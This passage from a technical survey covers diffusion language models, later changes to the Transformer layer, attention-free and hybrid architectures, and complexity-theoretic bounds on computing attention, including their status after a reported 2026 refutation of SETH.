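| Nemotron Diffusion (NVIDIA), 14 billion weights | 49 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 40.0 |

DiffusionGemma was almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. But DiffusionGemma scored lower on every test. The same weights did better when they generated text from left to right, by 15 points on AIME, so much of the loss comes from the way the model generates text. Google DeepMind attributes the lower scores to a short training run, a focus on speed and the model's shorter answers. Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on two of the three tests. However, its size is undisclosed and Google DeepMind could only estimate its speed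 through a public service, so the table doesn't show how it compares with a decoder of equal size.

Sahoo, Chen and colleagues tested DiffusionGemma independently in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which also presented a rival model. DiffusionGemma scored 70.7 on GPQA, close to Google DeepMind's figure, but solved only 18.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It produced 5.6 tokens per pass on those problems, compared with 28.9 on school mathematics, so its speed advantage shrinks on at least one kind of long, difficult task for which people now use language models.

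### What parallel writing costs

The speed also depends on how many people use the machine. With one user, a GPU spends most of its time loading weights from memory, so a pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one. But DiffusionGemma processes each token about 12 times, compared with once for a decoder, and this extra arithmetic becomes the bottleneck when many requests keep the processor busy. Google DeepMind found that Gemma 4 produced more total text than DiffusionGemma with about 32 or more simultaneous users, though DiffusionGemma hadn't yet been optimised for that setting.

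Generating text in blocks solves most of the problems with length and stored computation. Once a block is finished, DiffusionGemma processes it with a left-to-right mask and stores its keys and values, as a decoder does. It can add blocks until it produces an end marker. Finished blocks stay fixed, however, so later text can influence earlier words only within the same 256-token block. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) speeds up generation by working on overlapping blocks.

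Within a block, context from both sides can help. Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25 as it generated the reasoning below. This is a single chosen example, and a decoder that reasons before it answers avoids the problem.

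Predicting many tokens independently remains the main source of errors. *DiLaDiff* (2026) identifies it as the reason parallel generation works less well in practice than in theory. DiffusionGemma reduces these errors by accepting tokens in each pass only until their combined uncertainty reaches a set limit, but it still occasionally gets stuck repeating a word such as "the".

Some researchers are returning to continuous noise, which earlier systems applied to the tokens' vectors (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*).

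Sahoo and colleagues use diffusion only for drafting. Their model, Uno, is a decoder with 8 billion weights and a small set of extra weights for diffusion. It uses the extra weights to guess a block of tokens in one pass, then checks the guesses without those weights in a second pass. It keeps the guesses before the first rejected token and replaces that token. The check ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as ordinary left-to-right writing, so quality does not suffer. Uno was about 2.2 times as fast as the plain decoder for a single request and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once.

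## 2018–2026: changes to the Transformer and its rivals

Nearly all the models described so far build on the 2017 Transformer layer, but developers have since changed many of its details. Some changes make training more stable or raise scores, and others only save memory or time. A few research groups have tried to build models without attention.

### Changes inside the layer

The original layer normalises each vector after adding the sublayer's output to it. Current models normalise the sublayer's input instead:

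output = x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x))

The vector x now travels from the bottom of the network to the top through additions alone, and so do the corrections during training. In the old order, every layer rescaled both of them twice. By 2021 all current implementations had switched because the new order trains more effectively, according to Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*

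Position signals have moved from the embeddings into attention. Rotary position embeddings treat each pair of numbers in a query or key as an arrow in a plane, and turn the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose a query's arrow has length a and angle α, a key's has length b and angle β, and ω is the speed of rotation. With the query at position p and the key at position r, this pair adds the following to the dot product:

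a · b · cos(α − β + ω(p − r))

With rotary position embeddings, position affects the attention score only through the distance p − r between two tokens, whereas the sinusoidal encodings of 2017 only made distances easy to compute. The value vectors are not rotated and carry no position signal.

Rotation also makes it easier to extend a model to longer texts. Warner and colleagues first trained ModernBERT with rotation speeds set by a base of 10,000, as in the 2017 Transformer. For longer sequences, they raised the base to 160,000 in the layers with full attention. This slows the middle pair from 1/100 to 1/400 of a radian per token, so a distance of 4,096 tokens now produces the same angle as 1,024 tokens did before.

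Gated feed-forward layers multiply two transformed copies of the vector, number by number:

FFN(x) = (GeLU(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂) W₃

BERT already used GeLU, a smooth version of the max function. The original network had to add two features, such as "bank" and water, and cut off the result to detect them together. A gated layer can multiply them directly.

Sharing keys and values across heads saves memory when a decoder generates text. A model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads that use vectors of 128 numbers, stores 262,144 numbers for every token. At two bytes each, that comes to 4.3 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. If every four heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries, the total falls to 1.1 gigabytes. An encoder doesn't need to store keys and values from one step to the next, so it gains much less from sharing.

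Mixture-of-experts layers replace the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. This adds weights with almost no extra computation. Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA, has 550 billion weights but uses 55 billion for each token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

Local attention limits each token to a window of neighbours. Other sparse designs add a few tokens that can attend to the whole text. In ModernBERT, every third layer uses full attention, so distant tokens can still exchange information, and the rest use windows of 128 tokens. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a full layer compares 67 million pairs and a windowed layer about 1 million, so this arrangement makes about a third as many comparisons as full attention in every layer.

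FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes the same results as standard attention using less memory. A GPU has a small, fast memory on the chip and a large, slow one beside it, and ordinary code wrote the whole grid of attention scores to the slow one. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks that fit in the fast memory and never stores the whole grid. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length, but the memory needed grows only in proportion to the length.

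### Most proposed changes did not carry over

These replacements are the ones that lasted from a much longer list of proposed changes. Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested more than 40 modifications under equal conditions. Their baseline was a T5-like encoder-decoder with 223 million weights that already normalised before each sublayer. They pretrained every variant to predict hidden spans in the same web text, using the same settings, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, news summarisation and factual questions that a model must answer from memory. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

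The table shows a selection of the variants. A lower loss is better.

| Variant | Weights (millions) | Training steps per second | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | Factual questions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| GeLU instead of max | 223 | 3.58 | 1.838 | 75.8 | 25.1 | 26.5 |
| Gated layer with GeLU | 223 | 3.55 | 1.792 | 76.0 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
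| Simpler normalisation (RMS norm) | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.5 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Mixture of experts (Switch Transformer) | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.4 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| Design found by automated search (Evolved Transformer) | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.7 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
| One set of weights for all layers | 65 | 3.91 | 2.164 | 64.5 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| One layer applied repeatedly (Universal Transformer) | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.1 | 19.1 | 23.9 |

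Most variants did no better than the baseline overall. Those that helped mostly made small changes, such as gating, or used more weights or computation. Several of the other helpful variants had been invented in the software Narang's team used for the tests.

Switching to GeLU left the pretraining loss unchanged and slightly lowered the translation score, but raised the SuperGLUE score by 4.1 points. A baseline score that happened to be low is a more likely explanation than a real gain of that size, so the SuperGLUE scores need to be read with some care. The evidence for gating is stronger. Early in training, over five runs, the gated layer's loss was 0.052 below the baseline's, about ten times the variation between runs. A gated layer with no GeLU or max function did nearly as well, which suggests that the multiplication matters most. The mixture of experts had the best score of any variant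 on factual questions, as one would expect if feed-forward layers store knowledge.

New designs may need their own settings, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which earlier work had reported to beat the standard model. Two improved on the team's first attempt, but the best still had a loss of 2.265, against 2.182 for the baseline. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The team concluded that many improvements depend on details of the software or task in which their inventors first tested them.

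*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found much the same five years later, when it tested 20 newer changes in a decoder with 1.2 billion weights. Only two passed a strict test of statistical significance, and one of those broke down in all three runs with a 3-billion-weight model. The paper also reports that pretraining loss is a poor predictor of performance on later tasks. Narang's team had found a fairly strong link for SuperGLUE (rank correlation 0.87) and a weaker one for factual questions (0.69).

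### Language understanding without attention

The same experiments included variants that removed self-attention. Two used convolutions, and others, called Synthesizers, kept the weighted averages but did not compare tokens to find the weights. A "dense" Synthesizer computes each token's weights from that token alone, and a "random" one learns a single pattern of weights and applies it to every sentence.

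| In place of self-attention | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with self-attention | 1.838 | 71.7 | 26.6 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.989 | 63.1 | 24.7 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 58.3 | 17.0 |
| Synthesizer, dense | 1.962 | 61.0 | 26.6 |
| Synthesizer, random | 2.009 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| Dense Synthesizer added to self-attention | 1.840 | 74.0 | 26.7 |

The losses on SuperGLUE, between 8.6 and 17.4 points, are much too large to be noise. Translation quality hardly dropped with the Synthesizers, possibly because the decoder could still use ordinary attention to compare its tokens with the encoder's. SuperGLUE mostly tests how two pieces of text relate, which is hard for a network to judge if it never compares tokens.

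Yi Tay and colleagues at Google reached a compatible result in 2021. Earlier comparisons had usually set pretrained Transformers against convolutional networks without pretraining. When Tay's team pretrained both, the convolutional networks matched or beat the Transformers on several tasks that classify a single text, but fell well behind on tasks that compare two texts, such as MNLI and SQuAD. Much of the Transformer's apparent advantage on simple classification therefore came from pretraining.

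State-space layers were more successful. Like a recurrent network, such a layer updates a state of fixed size at every token:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

The update is linear, so each state can be written as one sum over the current and all earlier tokens, hₜ = B xₜ + AB xₜ₋₁ + A²B xₜ₋₂ and so on. A GPU can compute these sums for all positions in parallel, which is not possible with an LSTM. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

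In *Pretraining Without Attention* (2022), Junxiong Wang and colleagues trained an encoder on masked words, using state-space layers that ran in both directions and were combined by gating. The model matched BERT's accuracy on GLUE, and the team extended it to 4,096 tokens without approximations. This is the clearest evidence that BERT's training method does not need attention. However, GLUE's texts are short, so the best comparison with BERT came from inputs on which replacing attention saves little computation.

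In a plain state-space layer, an earlier token's influence depends only on how far back it is. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, makes the update depend on the current token, so the network can keep important words and ignore filler. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba matched Transformers twice its size at next-token prediction. Mamba processes text from left to right, so an encoder needs a second pass in the other direction. It has mainly influenced decoders, where long texts are common.

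### Hybrid models

A state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text, which was also the weakness of translation through a single vector. Several developers therefore keep full attention in some layers and use a cheaper operation in the others. One such operation, linear attention, replaces the softmax with a product of two transformed vectors, φ(q) · φ(k). The sum over all tokens can then be regrouped:

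Σⱼ (φ(q) · φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = φ(q) Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ vⱼ

The sum on the right doesn't involve the query. The model updates it once per token and reuses it for every later query, so linear attention is also a kind of recurrent network.

Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from autumn 2025, use three layers of gated linear attention for every layer of full attention. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model with 397 billion weights, reportedly keeps that ratio. The linear layers store a state of fixed size, so a decoder with this ratio stores up to three quarters fewer keys and values for a long text. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers.

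The evidence on quality is weaker. Moonshot compared Kimi Linear with a full-attention model trained in the same way and reported that the hybrid did better. Alibaba reported large savings for Qwen3-Next, but measured them against an older model without a mixture of experts, so the figures do not isolate the effect of linear attention. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in seven out of eight layers in its earlier models, but returned to full attention throughout with M2 in October 2025 because its developers found weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. Whether the savings justify the risk seems to depend on the length of the texts, and the savings are small for a classifier that reads 512 tokens.

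### Lower bounds on the cost of attention

Hybrid models give up exact softmax attention in most layers. An alternative would be to compute the same attention with fewer operations. Between 2022 and 2026, several theorists argued that no algorithm can do this for all inputs if a well-known logic problem is as hard as it seems.

That problem, k-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for N variables satisfies a formula made of many conditions, each involving at most k variables. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that as k grows, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^N choices. SETH is linked to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector from one list has a dot product of 0 with some vector from the other.

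1. Split the formula's variables into two halves. With 40 variables, each half has 2²⁰ possible settings, or about a million.
2. Write one vector for each setting, with a 1 for every condition that the setting leaves unsatisfied.
3. Two settings together satisfy the formula exactly when no condition has a 1 in both vectors, which means that their dot product is 0.

An algorithm that found such a pair in, say, n^1.9 steps would solve the formula in 2^(0.95N) steps and so refute SETH.

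Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, showed that a much faster algorithm for attention would also solve the orthogonal vectors problem much faster. They first turned the problem into one of finding a pair whose dot product reaches some threshold t, then used one list as queries and the other, multiplied by C = 2 ln n, as keys. In the simplest case, without the softmax's division, the output for each query q is the sum of e^(C·q·k) over all vectors k in the second list. If no pair reaches t, each sum is at most n · e^(C(t−1)). If a pair does, the sum for its query is at least e^(Ct), which is n times as large because e^C = n². Checking the n outputs for such a sum takes little time.

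Large scores are essential to this argument, and Alman and Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), located the boundary. For vectors whose length grows like log n, what matters is whether the largest number in the queries and keys stays well below √(log n). If it does, an algorithm can approximate attention in nearly linear time by replacing the exponential with a polynomial. A squared score for vectors of two numbers shows why this helps:

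(q · k)² = q₁²k₁² + 2q₁q₂k₁k₂ + q₂²k₂²

Each term of the polynomial is a factor from the query times a factor from the key, so the algorithm can add up the key factors once and reuse the totals for every query, as linear attention does. Larger scores need higher powers, and the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. Alman and Song proved that once the entries reach the order of √(log n), no algorithm can run in time n^c for any fixed c below 2 if SETH is true. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, found that real models rarely satisfy the condition on small entries, which limits the fast algorithm's practical use.

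These bounds concerned very precise approximations, with errors that shrink as a power of the text's length. In *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (September 2026), Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues extended them to the least precise approximations that are still useful. If all values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. They proved that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every input. Even preprocessing the stored keys for any polynomial amount of time does not make later generation much faster. These results do not rule out fast methods that work on typical texts, but Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that such methods have to exploit the structure of their inputs.

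### After the refutation of October 2026

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. In late October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time 2^(O(N log log N / √(log N))), and Anthropic published its own refutation. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the algorithm also refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of N.

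The theorems about attention still show that attention is slow if SETH holds, but they establish nothing about its speed if SETH is false. Fortnow adds that the consequences of a failed hypothesis may still be true. The bounds can also rest on a weaker assumption, the conjecture that no truly subquadratic algorithm solves the orthogonal vectors problem. Duman Keles's proof starts from that problem, so it carries over directly. The proofs of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck's team start from finding an approximately closest pair of vectors. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed that a truly subquadratic algorithm for this task would give one for orthogonal vectors too. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) also derives a quadratic bound for attention from the conjecture, for vectors whose length grows with n, however slowly.

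The conjecture is still open, according to Chukhin's *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026). The new SAT algorithms do not settle it. Any formula can be converted into two lists of vectors, but two arbitrary lists need not come from a formula with few variables, so a fast SAT algorithm doesn't help with them. Chukhin also proved, without any assumption, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need nearly n² gates to solve the problem for vectors of moderate length. Ordinary computers are not restricted in this way, so the result only modestly supports the conjecture.

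The orthogonal vectors conjecture has nonetheless lost the best argument for it, which was that refuting it would also refute SETH. In the same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted a similar conjecture, that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Their algorithm takes about n^1.9992. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture were also refuted, these proofs that attention is slow would lose their remaining support, but the refutation would not in itself provide a fast algorithm for attention. Even a truly subquadratic algorithm might not be useful. For a million items, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead.

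The best general algorithm, by Huang and Chen, computes softmax attention to high accuracy, with no limit on the size of the scores, in time that grows roughly as n^(2 − 2/(k+1)), where k is half the length of the query and key vectors, rounded down. This is almost linear for vectors of two or three numbers, but the exponent rises to 1.94 for the 64 numbers per head in the original Transformer and BERT. On a text of 8,192 tokens, that would cut the number of steps by about 40% at best, and the overhead that the formula leaves out would probably add far more steps than that.
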